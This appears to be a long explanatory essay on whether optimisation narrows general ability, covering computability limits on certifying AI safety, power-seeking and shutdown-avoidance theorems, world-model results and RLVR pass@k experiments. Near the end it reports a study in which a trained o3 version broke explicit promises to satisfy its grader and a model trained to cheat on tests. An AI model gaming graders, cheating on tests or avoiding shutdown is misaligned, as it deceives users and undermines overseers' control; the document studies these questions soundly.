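If A is accurate, G always stops, because it runs P only when A has correctly concluded that P always stops. But A can never reach this conclusion about G. If it did, someone could give G the pair (G, T), where T is the record of A reaching that conclusion. G would then have to run itself on the same pair and return an output different from its own, which is impossible. People who trust A can use this reasoning to prove that G always stops, so they can solve a problem that A cannot.

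An ordinary conversation can create the same difficulty. Suppose Ann never says anything false, and someone asks her, "Will your answer be no?" Both "yes" and "no" would be false, so she has to stay silent. Colleagues who trust her can work out that her answer will not be "no", but she cannot give that answer herself. Her silence is not evidence that she lacks general ability.

The human proof depends on the assumption that A is accurate. A could print the same proof in the form "if A is accurate, G always stops" without contradiction. A different system could also verify that G always stops, since G refers only to A. Panigrahy and Sharan consider an improved system, A′, that has learned to handle G, and point out that there will also be a program A′ cannot handle. Unlike J. R. Lucas and Roger Penrose, they do not claim that human reasoning exceeds what any machine can do.

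They extend the result in several ways. One version shows that, for some networks of T points, an accurate, trusted system needs nearly T steps to establish that one point is unreachable from another, although a short proof exists. Another version replaces perfect accuracy with *calibration*, which requires the system's stated probabilities to be within 0.25 of the true ones. For any calibrated system that always finishes its work, there is a program that stops with at least 99% probability but that the system always declines to judge.

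These are worst-case results, and Panigrahy and Sharan note that a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. Their definition of human-level reasoning disqualifies a system for a single failure, whereas most definitions of generality tolerate some failures. Panigrahy and Sharan describe the proof as "agnostic to the type of system". It assumes that A is a program but not that A has an objective, so it does not depend on optimisation.

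### Certificates of generality and safety

Rice's theorem is better suited to showing what examiners cannot determine about an agent. *The Relativity of AGI* uses it to argue that no algorithm can certify exactly which agents meet its definition of general intelligence, so an AI system cannot rely on such certificates when it improves itself. This avoids Schlereth's mistake because the conclusion is only about certification, and the proof assumes that some agent meets the definition.

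But Rice's theorem is about programs that may run forever, while every agent in this definition has a limited budget. If the list of tasks is finite and the agent's behaviour is not random, an examiner can run the agent on each task until it finishes or exhausts its budget, and then count the passes. If there are too many tasks for that, testing a random sample can give a reliable, though not certain, answer. An agent that fails 10% of its tasks has less than a 0.003% chance of passing all 100 tasks in a random sample.

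Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, applies Rice's theorem to safety and concludes that only narrow systems can have a lasting safety certificate. He models an AI system as a program and its updates as a fixed rule that turns each version into the next. The main theorem is that if the rule can turn at least some safe programs into unsafe ones, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the next update will preserve its status as safe or unsafe.

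Gumbau Mezquita then infers that a changing system can have a lasting certificate only once its behaviour stops changing. This goes from "no algorithm can decide for every program" to "no certificate exists for any program that keeps changing", and a small example shows that the inference fails. Call a program safe if it answers every input with a whole number from 0 to 99. The update rule compares the program's answers to the inputs 0 and 1:

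- If they are the same, the rule adds 1 to all of the program's answers and replaces 100 with 0.
- If they differ, the rule replaces the program with one that always answers 500.

This rule makes some safe programs unsafe, so the theorem applies to it. But a program that starts by answering 7 to everything will answer 8 after one update, 9 after the next, and so on up to 99, then 0 again. Its behaviour never stops changing, yet this short argument proves that it will always be safe. Developers could aim for systems whose permitted changes are simple enough to allow a proof of this kind.

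"Narrow" also has an unusual meaning in Gumbau Mezquita's argument, where a system is narrow once its behaviour has stopped changing, regardless of how many tasks it can do. A fixed model that could translate, write software and prove theorems would therefore be narrow. Like Myshko's definition of intelligence, this definition excludes systems that stop changing, but gives no independent reason to think they lack ability.

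Gumbau Mezquita accepts that an exhaustive search can determine whether a fixed system is safe in a fixed, finite environment, though the search may take far too long. Chess, for example, is finite but has roughly 10⁴⁴ positions. Certifying safety across all possible finite environments, however, is undecidable. Gumbau Mezquita also argues that a second AI system could not solve the problem by supervising the first, because a supervisor able to check a general system would itself be general and would need its own supervisor.

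The paper's update rule can be any computable change, whether or not the change improves the system's score on an objective, so the theorem applies to a system that rewrites itself using a pseudorandom number generator as well as to one that optimises. The paper does not claim that self-modifying systems are in fact unsafe.

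## Theorems that link goal pursuit to keeping options

The limits from learning theory and computability apply to every kind of system. Other theorems, specifically about systems that pursue goals, count against the incompatibility claim. The best known shows that the optimal policy for most goals leads to the part of the environment with more places to end up. Another shows that an agent able to achieve many different goals must have learned how its environment works.

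### Counting reward functions

Turner and colleagues asked what optimal policies have in common when the environment stays the same and the reward function varies. Their main theorem is about far-sighted agents, which maximise average reward over unlimited time. Early rewards don't affect this average, so the theorem compares *long-run patterns*, each of which gives the share of time the agent eventually spends in each state.

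In the five-ending example, where C, D and E are behind the hub, the agent stays in whichever ending it reaches, so there are five long-run patterns, one for each ending.

The theorem compares two sets of patterns that are available from the same state, under two conditions:

- Swapping some pairs of states turns every pattern in the smaller set into a pattern in the larger set.
- Any other pattern that could be optimal uses none of the states that appear in the two sets.

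The example meets both conditions. Swapping A with C and B with D turns the set {A, B} into {C, D}, which is part of {C, D, E}, and no other patterns exist. By the theorem, the best ending is therefore behind the hub for most reward functions.

"Most" has a technical meaning here. Turner and colleagues take a reward function R and list every version of it that has the same rewards in different states. They call this list the *orbit* of R. A claim holds for most reward functions if the following is true of every orbit:

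$$\#\{R' \in \text{orbit}(R) : \text{larger set strictly better}\} \;\ge\; \#\{R' \in \text{orbit}(R) : \text{smaller set strictly better}\}$$

Suppose the five endings have rewards of 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 in some order. (The rewards at the start and the hub do not matter in the long run.) The 5 is at C, D or E in 72 of the 120 possible orders, so going to the hub is optimal in 3/5 of them. The probability that going to the hub is optimal is also 3/5 if each state's reward is drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, because the highest reward is then equally likely to be at any ending.

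The proof pairs reward functions instead of calculating proportions. If the rewards at A, B, C, D and E are 5, 1, 2, 3 and 4, the agent should go to A. Swapping A with C and B with D moves the 5 to C, so the agent should now go to the hub. The same swap turns each of the 48 orders that favour A or B into one that favours the hub, and no two of them become the same order. At least as many orders therefore favour the hub as favour A or B. The hub has 24 more because the swap leaves E unchanged, so the 24 orders with the 5 at E are not paired with any order that favours A or B.

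The pairing works even when the original reward function is heavily biased. If A has a reward of 1 and every other state has 0, the orbit has seven members, one for each state that could hold the 1. Three favour the hub, two favour A or B, and two produce ties because the 1 is at the start or the hub, where the agent cannot stay.

The best-known consequence is that if A represents shutdown, a far-sighted agent with independent random rewards prefers some other ending 4/5 of the time. Turner and colleagues apply the same reasoning to a position in the video game Pac-Man where moving left means immediate death. The player can reach thousands of long-run patterns by going elsewhere, so most reward functions, including ones unrelated to the game's usual score, favour staying alive.

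A related theorem covers agents with any discount rate, but it requires a stricter symmetry in which the states along the way must match as well as the destinations. The five-ending example lacks this symmetry, since the agent reaches A directly but has to pass through the hub to reach C. An extremely short-sighted agent picks the next state with the highest reward, so it goes to the hub only 1/3 of the time. If A and B were behind a second hub, the symmetry would hold, and going to the hub with three endings would be optimal for most reward functions at every discount rate.

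### Open options and a single outcome

Every optimal agent in these counts still finishes in one ending, with no options left. This is compatible with the theorem, which is about the agent's route to that ending. An agent whose best ending is D moves to the hub, where it has 1.58 bits of empowerment, and then to D, where it has none. Its outcome entropy is 0 throughout, because anyone who knows its reward function can predict which ending it will reach.

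The incompatibility argument works only if optimisers lose more options than other agents do. After one move, they have lost fewer on average. With independent random rewards, 60% of far-sighted optimisers are at the hub, so their average empowerment is 0.95 bits. A random mover is at the hub a third of the time and averages 0.53 bits. After two moves, both have 0 bits of empowerment.

An agent that already knows its goal goes to the hub because its best ending is on that side, where more of the endings are, and not because it wants to have choices. If the agent must instead make its first move before it learns which of the five endings it has to reach, it can still succeed 3/5 of the time from the hub but only 1/5 of the time from A or B, so the optimal plan now includes keeping options open.

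Going where there are more options is not always optimal, even on average. Turner and colleagues describe an environment in which moving north leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and moving north-east leads to one with a POWER of 2/3. With independent uniform rewards, north is optimal 1/3 of the time and north-east 2/3, because the higher-POWER state is a detour for most goals. In the same way, someone who wants one of two nearby shops has no reason to walk to a junction that also leads to a third.

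### Resources from regions an agent does not value

An earlier model by Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares (2015), set out in detail in *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad, 2024), divides the universe into separate regions. At each step the agent distributes resources among the regions and acts in each one, and its total utility is the sum of its utilities for the regions. If the agent does not care about a region and could use that region's resources to gain utility elsewhere, every optimal strategy extracts resources from it. The same holds for a region the agent does care about, as long as the gain elsewhere is greater than the most it could lose in that region.

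Benson-Tilsen and Soares illustrate this with regions made of bits. Turning a 1 into a permanently disordered X releases one unit of energy, and turning a 0 into a 1 uses one unit. The agent values the 1s in each region according to that region's weight. If a 1 is worth one point in the first region and three in the second, the agent gains two points by destroying a 1 in the first region to create one in the second.

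Optimisation in this model narrows the possible states of the world while increasing what the agent can do. The first region can end up containing only Xs, and the agent has more energy to spend elsewhere. A proof that measured only the loss of order in the first region would show that optimisation destroys options other than the agent's own.

### Agents with many goals and their models of the world

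Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that an agent that can achieve a wide range of goals must have learned a model of its environment. A *world model* here means an estimate of the chance that each action in each state leads to each possible next state.

The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, that its probabilities do not change over time, that the agent observes it fully, and that every state is reachable from every other. The agent has a goal-conditioned policy and always responds the same way to the same history and goal.

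Goals can be sequences, such as reaching one state and then another, or alternatives, such as fixing a machine or finding an engineer. The depth of a goal is the number of steps in its longest sequence. An agent is competent up to depth n, with failure rate δ, if for every goal of that depth or less:

$$P(\text{agent achieves the goal}) \ge (1-\delta)\,\max_{\pi} P(\text{policy } \pi \text{ achieves the goal})$$

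A δ of 0.1 therefore means that the agent succeeds at least 90% as often as the best possible policy. Let P be the true chance of some transition and P̂ the estimate that an observer can obtain from the agent's policy. For n greater than 1, the theorem guarantees:

$$\left|\hat P - P\right| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

The proof extracts the agent's estimate by giving it either-or goals and seeing which alternative it chooses. In the earlier example, a commuter's train is punctual nine times out of ten. To find out what the commuter knows, someone could set them the goal of either buying a red ticket and having at most k punctual trains in the next 200 journeys, or buying a blue ticket and having more than k. A competent commuter buys blue when k is 150 and red when k is 195. They switch when k is near 180, which reveals an estimate of about 90%, even if they have never put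 a number on it.

For a transition with a true probability of 0.9 and an agent with a failure rate of 0.1, the formula limits the error to 0.14 at depth 11 and 0.03 at depth 201. For an agent with a failure rate of 0.9, the limit is also 0.03 at depth 1,801. So even an agent that often fails must have an accurate model if it has this minimum level of success at very long tasks.

The guarantee is weak for rare events. If the true probability is 0.001, an agent with a depth of 201 and a failure rate of 0.1 could be wrong by 0.003, which is three times the true probability. Richens and colleagues also proved that even a perfect agent need not contain any useful information about the probabilities if it aims only at the next state, because it has to know only which action is more likely to work, not how likely.

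The theorem shows that the agent's policy contains the information in the model, because an algorithm can recover it from the policy alone. The model may not exist as a separate component that the agent consults. When Richens and colleagues tried the algorithm on trained agents, the average error fell as the agents learned to achieve deeper goals, and the recovered models were accurate even for agents that seriously violated the competence assumption. A follow-up, *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026), extends the result to agents that cannot observe everything.

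This work defines a perfect agent as one that, for each goal in the set, maximises the chance of achieving it. Like the goal-conditioned agent in the five-ending example, it is both a complete optimiser and as general as any agent could be over those goals. Such an agent exists in any finite environment, since one can combine the best policy for each goal into a single policy. No valid proof can therefore show that optimisation and generality exclude each other under these definitions. A proof could still show that such an agent would need too much computation for anyone to build or run it in a complicated environment.

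An agent with a single goal may need to know very little. In the five-ending example, an agent that always goes to A needs to know only one move. The incompatibility argument is strongest on this point, since an agent optimising one narrow goal has no reason to learn about anything unrelated to it. If the agent is instead optimising its performance over many goals, it has a reason to learn about nearly everything that affects them.

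### Varied training

The world-model theorem assumes a competent agent and does not explain how training would produce one. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, studied the training process in *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), which Teun van der Weij wrote with colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research. The paper introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a mathematical framework for measuring which pressures make a model trait more common during reinforcement learning. Van der Weij and colleagues verified it in experiments with different training pipelines and models.

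One such pressure could come from the variety of the training tasks. Suppose a model has a trick for each task and a general strategy that works on every task. Each trick starts out 1,000 times as common as the general strategy, and each round of training makes a successful approach 10% more common. After 100 rounds on one task, that task's trick and the general strategy have grown by the same factor, so the trick is still 1,000 times as common. If the 100 rounds are spread evenly over 20 tasks, each trick grows for only five rounds while the general strategy grows for all 100. The general strategy ends up more than eight times as common as any trick.

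*Physics of RL*, an essay with an earlier toy model, hypothesises that more varied training makes *reward-seeking* more likely. A reward-seeking model reasons about what will earn reward and acts accordingly. In the toy model, reward-seeking can come to dominate even if it is very rare at first, if training is diverse enough. The rarer it is at first, the more diverse training must be for this to happen.

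Both calculations suggest that the effect of optimisation depends on how varied the training is, but they do not show that varied training always produces useful general ability. Reward-seeking, for example, transfers widely but can still go wrong, because a model that has learned to satisfy graders may serve users badly when their wants differ from what graders reward.

### Thorstad's five challenges

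David Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, argues that power-seeking theorems give little support to the claim that advanced AI is likely to disempower humanity permanently, which is the conclusion people most often cite them for. That conclusion requires both that power would help with many goals and that agents are likely to pursue it to a catastrophic extent. Thorstad points out that money would help with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank for it even if he could get away with it.

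Thorstad's first challenge, "premise shifting", is that the theorems prove a different claim from the one the argument depends on. Turner and colleagues proved results about keeping options and avoiding shutdown, but only conjectured that optimal agents would accumulate resources at the expense of others. Thorstad cites the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who also finds a tendency to preserve options but argues that disempowering humans might remove some, for example by leaving fewer agents to interact with.

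Thorstad calls the next challenge the "wise fool problem". The argument assumes agents clever enough to overcome human opposition, yet the models represent them as simple reward maximisers that cannot consider reasons against what they are doing. In a later paper, Turner and Prasad Tadepalli speculate that advanced training would give agents internal goals that vary with the reward settings, so that most settings would produce power-seeking. Thorstad replies that this speculation goes well beyond what they proved and still covers only reinforcement learning agents.

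The most serious challenge to the counting method concerns "designer neutrality". The theorems treat every arrangement of rewards in an orbit alike, but people design AI systems for particular purposes. Thorstad imagines an agent that could help an old lady, mug her, insult her or murder her. Most rearrangements of the true moral values of these acts would favour one of the other acts over helping, but that does not make a decent agent likely to harm her. The same problem affects the model of Benson-Tilsen and Soares. If designers give the human region the highest weight, the agent moves resources from other regions into the human one.

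Turner and colleagues recognise this limitation. They write that counting is appropriate only without prior information, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, though it may be hard to find one that does not encourage harmful power-seeking. Whether it is hard is an engineering question that cannot be resolved from the symmetry of the environment.

Thorstad's fourth challenge, "threat durability", is that some of the dangers in the models have simple fixes. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large group of states that the agent can never leave and where it does something harmless, such as counting sheep. Suppose A in the five-ending example is a Dreamland with six rooms that the agent can stay in or move between. There are now ten places to settle, six of them in Dreamland. If the rewards are random and independent, the agent should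 go to Dreamland 60% of the time and to the hub only 30%.

The theorem is correct, but the Dreamland example weakens its use as a warning. If real agents would go to Dreamland, designers have an easy way to make them harmless. If they would instead realise that one room for counting sheep is much like another, then the number of states is not a good guide to what they will do, and the original argument about shutdown also fails.

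The remaining challenge, "amorality", is that the theorems describe agents with little or no moral understanding or motivation. Thorstad notes that existing AI systems can reproduce a wide range of human moral judgements, so anyone who expects a superintelligent system to ignore them has to explain why. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, he also criticises the leading defences of the claim that power is useful for most goals, and concludes that none establishes a strong enough version of it.

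The last two challenges matter much less to the dispute about generality. A system could be harmless or morally admirable and still need options to do its work. Those who reject the incompatibility claim also do not have to show that optimisers will seize power.

### Trained agents and realistic goals

Turner and colleagues proved their theorems for perfectly optimal policies in environments with finitely many states. They expect the main conclusions to generalise, but they warn that learned policies are rarely optimal, that most real tasks are only partly observable, and that irregular randomness can break the symmetry. One of their environments shows how much imperfection can matter. One side has two easy endings, and the other has one easy ending and two that are almost undiscoverable. With independent random rewards, the side with three endings is best for a perfect agent 3/5 of the time.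 An agent that does not know the hidden actions should go to the side with two endings 2/3 of the time.

The choice of goals can matter just as much. The table shows how often the hub is the best first move in the five-ending example.

| Goals and agent | Hub is the best first move |
|---|---|
| Independent random rewards, far-sighted agent | 60% |
| Independent random rewards, extremely short-sighted agent | 33% |
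| Independent random rewards, A replaced by a six-room Dreamland | 30% |
| Reward at A half the time, otherwise at one of the other four endings at random | 37.5% |
| Reward always at A | 0% |
| Reward always at C | 100% |

The theorem is consistent with every row because it counts the versions in an orbit regardless of how often each version occurs in practice. Predicting what AI systems will do requires estimating those frequencies from evidence about the goals that developers and users choose.

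### Limits that also apply to the incompatibility proofs

The incompatibility proofs depend just as much on the choice of goal. A proof that assumes a permanent goal at A covers only one row of the table, where optimisation always closes off the hub. If the permanent goal were at C instead, optimisers would always go to the hub, so neither result holds for optimisation in general.

Both sides also rely on perfect optimisation. In the reconstruction of the strongest proof, outcome entropy reaches zero only as optimisation strength grows without limit. The objection that trained models are not perfect optimisers therefore applies as much to inferring from this kind of theorem that a model will lose its options as to inferring from Turner's theorem that it will keep them open.

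Irreversibility also matters to both results. Turner and colleagues proved that if two states can each reach the other in one step, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, their POWER differs by at most 1 − γ. For a far-sighted agent with a γ of 0.99, the difference is no more than 0.01. If such an agent can immediately undo every step, it can hardly lose its options, so it has almost nothing to gain by protecting them. Richens and colleagues assume that every state remains reachable, so their theorem does not cover the five-ending example or any other environment in which the agent can get permanently stuck.

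Dreamland shows that the number of options depends on how someone divides the world into states. The earlier hats and hooks example raises the same difficulty for a proof that optimisation reduces empowerment.

*The Brittle Superintelligence* imagines an agent that could dismantle the biosphere but could not learn from the history of failed companies, a counterpart to Thorstad's wise fool problem. Premise shifting is also possible in both directions, because having options is not the same as being able to use them. An agent that always goes through the hub to C keeps more options after its first move than one that always goes to A, yet each can do exactly one of the five tasks. Neither Turner's theorem nor a narrow outcome therefore settles whether optimisers are general.

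The incompatibility claim is about all optimisers, so a single general optimiser is enough to refute it, and the perfect goal-conditioned agent is one. Opponents of the claim would need to show that such agents are common, or that most goals favour keeping options, only if they wanted to predict how optimisers usually behave. That would require realistic assumptions about goals and training, which the theorems do not supply.

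## Experiments on whether optimisation narrows a system

The theorems on both sides describe ideal agents, so they cannot show how ordinary training changes a system. The most detailed experiments on this question concern *reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards*, which trains language models on problems whose answers a program can check. The model attempts each problem several times, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Researchers then compare the trained model with the base model it started from.

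### Base models and trained models

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) made this comparison for maths, programming and visual reasoning. Most of the maths tests used Qwen2.5 models with 7, 14 or 32 billion parameters. The researchers gave both versions of each model the same prompts and sampling settings, then compared their pass@k, the share of problems solved within k attempts.

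The trained models did better with one attempt, but the base models overtook them on every maths benchmark as the number of attempts (k) rose into the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of quantitative problems, the 32-billion-parameter base model was about 9 percentage points ahead at k = 128. In a separate training run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt (pass@1) rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) gradually fell.

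A model may reach the right number by faulty reasoning, so lucky guesses could have produced this pattern. To check, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest school maths problems that each model had solved. The base model had at least one correctly reasoned solution for 24 of its 25 problems, and the trained model for 23 of 25. The same pattern appeared on the programming problems, where a program is very unlikely to pass all its tests by luck.

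Yue and colleagues conclude that this kind of training helps models find solutions they could already produce, but does not teach them new ways of reasoning. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) supports this with 29 school maths problems that a small model answered wrongly by default before training and correctly afterwards. The base model solved each problem within 64 attempts, with an average success rate of 23.5% per attempt. The paper also found that longer training modestly improved the model's reasoning, but improved its answer formatting much more.

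### What one attempt and many attempts measure

Pass@1 and pass@256 can move in opposite directions because they reward different things. Suppose a test has two problems, and training changes a model's chance of solving each in a single attempt as follows:

| Model | Problem A | Problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 30% | 2% | 16% | 99.7% |
| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

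The trained model is nearly three times as good when the user wants a single answer, but only half as good when the user can make 256 attempts and recognise a correct answer among them.

Each problem is a separate goal, so pass@k measures the range of goals a system can achieve with k attempts at each. The same training can widen that range when k is 1 and narrow it when k is 256. Pass@k also depends on how much a model's attempts vary, because more varied attempts are more likely to include a rare success.

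A single success is also weak evidence of an ability. If a model has a 0.1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt, it has a 23% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts and a 99.97% chance in 8,192, so whether the problem counts as "solvable" depends on the number of attempts. Some of the apparent changes in which problems a model can solve during training will also be due to chance.

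### Training length and choice of task

Results from ProRL (2025), an NVIDIA method for training over thousands of steps, seemed to contradict Yue and colleagues. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), ProRL's developers reported that the model kept gaining new abilities on some difficult programming tasks and unfamiliar tasks, but plateaued on others.

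In *The Invisible Leash* (Wu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025), several of those developers later helped test ProRL models with far more attempts, up to 16,384 for some tasks. The second version of the ProRL model solved 48 questions that its starting model never solved, but failed on 175 that the starting model had solved. Both models solved another 2,388.

The results varied greatly by task. On hard graph-colouring puzzles, ProRL raised the success rate for one attempt from 12% to 96%, but it and its starting model both solved every puzzle within 2,048 attempts. On a task about counting animals' legs, ProRL scored 28% with one attempt, against 4% for its starting model, but 30% against 40% with 1,024 attempts. On three other tasks, ProRL was still ahead at the largest number of attempts tested. Losses also exceeded gains in two larger models with 14 billion parameters, but the changes were small.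 One of them lost 23 of the more than 2,400 questions its starting model had solved, and gained 8 others.

More training often makes the losses worse. Wu and colleagues followed another small model for 300 training steps and found that its pass@256 on olympiad problems fell from 88.0% to 79.7%. On AIME 2025, an American maths competition, its pass@256 rose from 70.0% to 73.3% partway through but ended at 66.7%. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that over the last three-quarters of training, from the 5th to the 20th pass through the training problems, average pass@1 on two harder benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

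The number of attempts during training also matters. ProRL's gains stopped after about 3,000 training steps with 16 attempts per problem. In *BroRL*, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025) continued training that model with 512 attempts per problem, and its performance began to improve again. Their explanation is that correct steps the model does not try can lose probability as others gain it. A step with a 1% chance is missing from 85% of sets of 16 samples, but from only 0.6% of sets of 512. A smaller increase may not be enough. When Yue and colleagues went from 8 attempts to 32, pass@k improved slightly, but the base model still scored higher at large k.

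### Losses of entropy and of rare solutions

Reinforcement learning usually makes a model's outputs less varied, which could explain why the trained model does worse than the base model when both get many attempts. Yue and colleagues tested this by raising the trained model's sampling temperature, a setting that makes its choices more random, until its output entropy matched the base model's. This helped a little, but the trained model still fell behind, so lost entropy is only part of the explanation.

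The result also depends on which entropy the researchers measure. In the ProRL model, average entropy per *token*, or piece of text, rose from 0.44 to 0.52, while the entropy of its final answers, which directly measures the spread of outcomes, fell from 1.30 to 0.66. Wu and colleagues found that accuracy rose from 54.5% to 65.4% at the same time. When a problem has one correct answer, a perfect solver always gives that answer, so its final-answer entropy is zero. *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that the relationship between entropy and performance depended heavily on the task, so entropy is a poor substitute for measuring performance.

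*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (Zhou, 2026) traces the losses to problems that the base model can solve, but rarely. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of solving a problem and training uses groups of eight attempts. All eight fail in 92% of these groups. The usual algorithm, GRPO, learns by comparing attempts within a group, so it learns nothing from the groups where every attempt fails. Meanwhile, training on other problems changes the same parameters and may eliminate the rare solution before the algorithm reinforces it.

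### Training that improves both measures

If this explanation is right, developers should be able to avoid many of the losses by changing which problems they train on. Zhou's method trains as usual on problems the base model solves at least once in eight attempts. On the others, it adds a penalty that keeps the model close to its original behaviour.

Yuan and colleagues took nearly the opposite approach. Even one success in eight attempts suggests that the model would almost certainly solve the problem within 256, so further training on it can hardly improve pass@256. They therefore concentrated training on problems with few or no successes, where the algorithm can still learn by making failed approaches less likely. The table compares both methods with standard GRPO.

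| Study | Test | Training | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhou | Omni-MATH | None | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| | | Standard | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| | | Modified | 29.0% | 73.0% |
| Yuan and colleagues | MATH-500 | None | 64.5% | 96.2% |
| | | Standard | 77.5% | 93.0% |
| | | Modified | 75.6% | 96.6% |
| Yuan and colleagues | AIME 2025 | None | 7.4% | 53.3% |
| | | Standard | 10.8% | 46.7% |
| | | Modified | 9.9% | 63.3% |

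Some of these differences are small. The fall from 69.1% to 68.3% is about the size of the variation between training runs, and AIME 2025 has only 30 questions, so a rise of ten percentage points means three more questions. Zhou reports that standard training lost an average of 654 of the rarely solved problems but only 201 problems overall. These counts seem inconsistent, so the pass rates are safer evidence.

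Even so, both modified methods improved pass@1 without reducing pass@256. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) reports increases in both measures for Qwen, Llama and DeepSeek models. Its method finds problems near or beyond the limit of what the model can solve, gives the model guidance from a teacher, and then uses reinforcement learning to consolidate what it has learned.

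These exceptions show why a measured trade-off is not an impossibility result. An experiment can show that one training method raised one score and lowered another in particular models, but an impossibility result would have to hold for every method, including the modified ones, which also optimise an objective.

Supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to give a higher probability to worked solutions, is also a form of optimisation and provides further evidence. Wu and colleagues compared it with a reinforcement learning algorithm, using the same base model and problems. With 256 attempts, supervised fine-tuning maintained or increased the number of questions solved on all six benchmarks, while reinforcement learning reduced it on four. On Minerva, reinforcement learning solved 40.8% of questions with one attempt, compared with 36.0% for supervised fine-tuning, but with 256 attempts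 it solved 55.2%, compared with 66.9%. Yue and colleagues also found that a model trained on a stronger model's reasoning beat its base model at every number of attempts they tested.

### Tasks that need several steps

Tasks that require a model to use tools can reverse this ranking. In *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026) trained a model to answer questions with a search tool. Some questions needed two independent searches, while others needed a second search that depended on the first, such as finding the nationality of a film's director without knowing who directed it. Supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning used the same 200 training questions. The table shows how many of 100 test questions each model solved at least once in 64 attempts, with up to five rounds of searching where a search tool was available.

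| Questions | Base | Supervised | Reinforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, with no search tool | 84 | 89 | 84 |
| Two independent searches | 82 | 85 | 86 |
| Second search depends on the first | 77 | 73 | 81 |

Reinforcement learning on search questions did not reduce the number of maths problems solved. The model solved more search questions after training, but the evidence that training helped is weak. On the dependent searches, the trained model gained five questions and lost one compared with the base model. If gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would happen 22% of the time. The difference between the two training methods is clearer. The model trained with reinforcement learning solved nine questions that the model trained with supervised fine-tuning missed, and the reverse happened only once.

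A model can achieve more without learning any new basic skills. Zhai and colleagues found that training mainly improved how the model used the information it retrieved, not what it searched for. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) studied models that operate a computer by typing commands and found that reinforcement learning mostly changed how they selected and combined skills they already had.

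All these pass@k tests measure the range of problems a model can solve within a few kinds of task, so they provide little evidence about whether training in one field damages ability in others. *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* describes controlled experiments on that question, in which reinforcement learning on maths preserved or improved several other abilities more reliably than supervised fine-tuning did.

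### A theorem about the trade-off

*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (Liu, 2026) represents a model as a mixture of strategies, each with a fixed chance of solving each problem. Training shifts the mixture towards the strategies that work best on average, following the same exponential formula as the reconstruction of the strongest incompatibility proof. Liu proves that if every strategy can solve some problems that no other strategy can, the trade-off is unavoidable, because any shift that raises pass@1 must make at least one problem harder to solve.

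Suppose 60 of 100 problems can only be solved with algebra and the other 40 only with a diagram. A model that chooses each method half the time has a pass@1 of 50%. If training makes it choose algebra 80% of the time, pass@1 rises to 56%, but success on the diagram problems falls from 50% to 20%. The average chance of solving a problem at least once in ten attempts falls from 99.9% to 95.7%.

The proof works because the model chooses its strategy without considering the problem. A model that used algebra for the algebra problems and diagrams for the others would solve all 100 on the first attempt. Liu also proves that if each problem has its own independent policy, idealised training never makes any problem harder. The trade-off affects a fixed policy but not a goal-conditioned one. It also disappears if one strategy is at least as good as the others on every problem.

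Real language models fall between these cases, because they respond to the problem but use the same parameters for every problem. They can also improve their strategies, which stay fixed in Liu's model. The paper's conclusion that "Reinforcement cannot widen the reasoning frontier" is therefore largely built into its assumptions. Liu interprets Zhou's improved results as a sign that standard training was inefficient, and expects the base model to regain its lead beyond 256 attempts, which is where the published data stop.

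### A single aim across many tasks

Training may also change what a model aims for. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) examines whether more reinforcement learning makes a model favour what its grader rewards over what its users or developers want. The grader is the automated process that scores the model's outputs. A model trying to satisfy the grader usually behaves just like one trying to help, so the researchers made the two goals conflict.

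The researchers took an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3 model from a training run that included no safety training. They trained two copies of each version on different sets of invented documents. One set implied that the grader rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other set implied the reverse. The researchers then gave each copy a programming task that it could finish only by breaking an explicit promise. The table shows how often each version broke its promise.

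| Version of o3 | Grader believed to reward finishing | Grader believed to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The late version was much more sensitive to what it believed about the grader. Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend across 14 programming evaluations, using arbitrary preferences such as whether code should contain double quotation marks. On average, sensitivity to the grader's preferences rose during training, but it changed little when the documents described a conflict between users' and developers' preferences. In a separate experiment, training another model to cheat on tests increased its average shift towards the grader's preferences from 33 to 86 percentage points.

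This suggests that a single aim, satisfying the grader, can persist across many tasks and produce opposite behaviour in different situations. The experiment measures how much outcomes vary under each belief, not the range of outcomes the system could achieve. For the promise task, the average entropy of the action given the belief falls from 0.88 bits in the early version to 0.50 in the late one, while the mutual information between belief and action rises from 0.02 bits to 0.50. The late version's behaviour is therefore more predictable once its belief is known, but it varies more between beliefs, like that of the goal-conditioned agent in the five-ending example.

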